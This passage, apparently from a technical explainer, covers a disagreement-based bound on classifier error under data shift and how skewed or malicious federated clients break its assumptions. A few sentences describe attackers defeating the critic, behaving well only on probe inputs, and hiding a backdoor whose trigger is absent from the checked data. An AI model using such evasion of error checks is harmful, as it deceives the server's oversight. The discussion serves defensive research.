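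target error ≤ source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T) )

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples.

Suppose a model is wrong about 8% of 10,000 source pictures, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of those pictures and on 25% of 10,000 target pictures. The first terms give 8 + (25 − 3) = 30%. With δ = 0.01, the last term adds 3.4 points, so the model should be wrong about no more than 33.4% of the target pictures.

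The critic, a classifier trained to disagree with the model, stands in for the unknown true labels. If even the critic disagrees with the model on only a few target pictures, the model is probably wrong on only a few. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular model fail. They also state that any method needs some assumption to bound error when the data changes.

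On 11 image datasets, the version of the bound that uses logits held in 98.9% of cases with most training methods. Four methods that estimate the error directly underestimated the true error in 70% to 88% of the same cases. But the bound was less precise, differing from the true error by 15 points on average, compared with 7 for the best of the four estimates.

The bound held in only 75% of cases when training was designed to make source and target data hard to tell apart. Such training also makes it harder for a critic to agree on source data while disagreeing on target data. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes a related risk, that a critic trained with an unsuitable loss finds too little disagreement, so the bound is too tight and may be false.

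### Conditions that a federation breaks

Each of these results depends on conditions that skewed data or malicious clients can break.

| Result | Main conditions | Honest clients with skewed data | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from agreement rates | Independent errors; most models beat chance | Make the same mistakes on classes they lack | Can agree on false answers |
| Disagreement equals error | The group is calibrated | May give a common class too many votes | Can send identical answers, so that they never disagree |
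| Known reference plus disagreement | The reference's error is known on relevant inputs | May have data unlike the probe inputs | Can behave well on the probe inputs only |
| Rosenfeld and Garg's bound | Labelled source data; a good enough critic | Have private labels for different classes | Can report a false source error or design a model to defeat the critic |

Calibration can hold even when client data is skewed. Suppose half of the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and every client gives every picture the one label it trained on. If half of the clients trained on cats and half on dogs, two randomly chosen clients in a large federation disagree half the time, and each client is wrong half the time, so disagreement equals error. If nine in ten clients trained on cats, disagreement falls to 18% while the error rate stays at 50%. For clients as extreme as these, disagreement is a reliable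 estimate of error only if the mix of clients matches the mix of pictures, and a server without labels has no information about either mix.

Malicious clients are a more basic problem for Rosenfeld and Garg's bound, because an attacker can choose a model to oppose the true labels, even though the labels themselves may not have been chosen adversarially. Honest labelled source data would expose a crude attack of this kind, but would not reveal a backdoor if neither the source nor the target pictures contained the trigger.

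Nobody appears to have published a test of whether disagreement tracks error among federated clients. The nearest evidence is the second row of results from Jiang and colleagues, where two networks started from the same parameters and trained on different data. But those parameters were random, each network trained until it fitted its data almost perfectly, and the data were two random halves of one dataset. A federated client starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, trains briefly, and may have examples from only two or three classes.

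Such a test would be easy to run, because benchmark datasets come with labels that researchers can withhold from the simulated server and use to measure error. Researchers could record both disagreement and error in every round for several levels of skew, with and without attackers. Tijani and colleagues already plan to test LiBRA with skewed data and adaptive attackers, and could record both measures in the same experiments.
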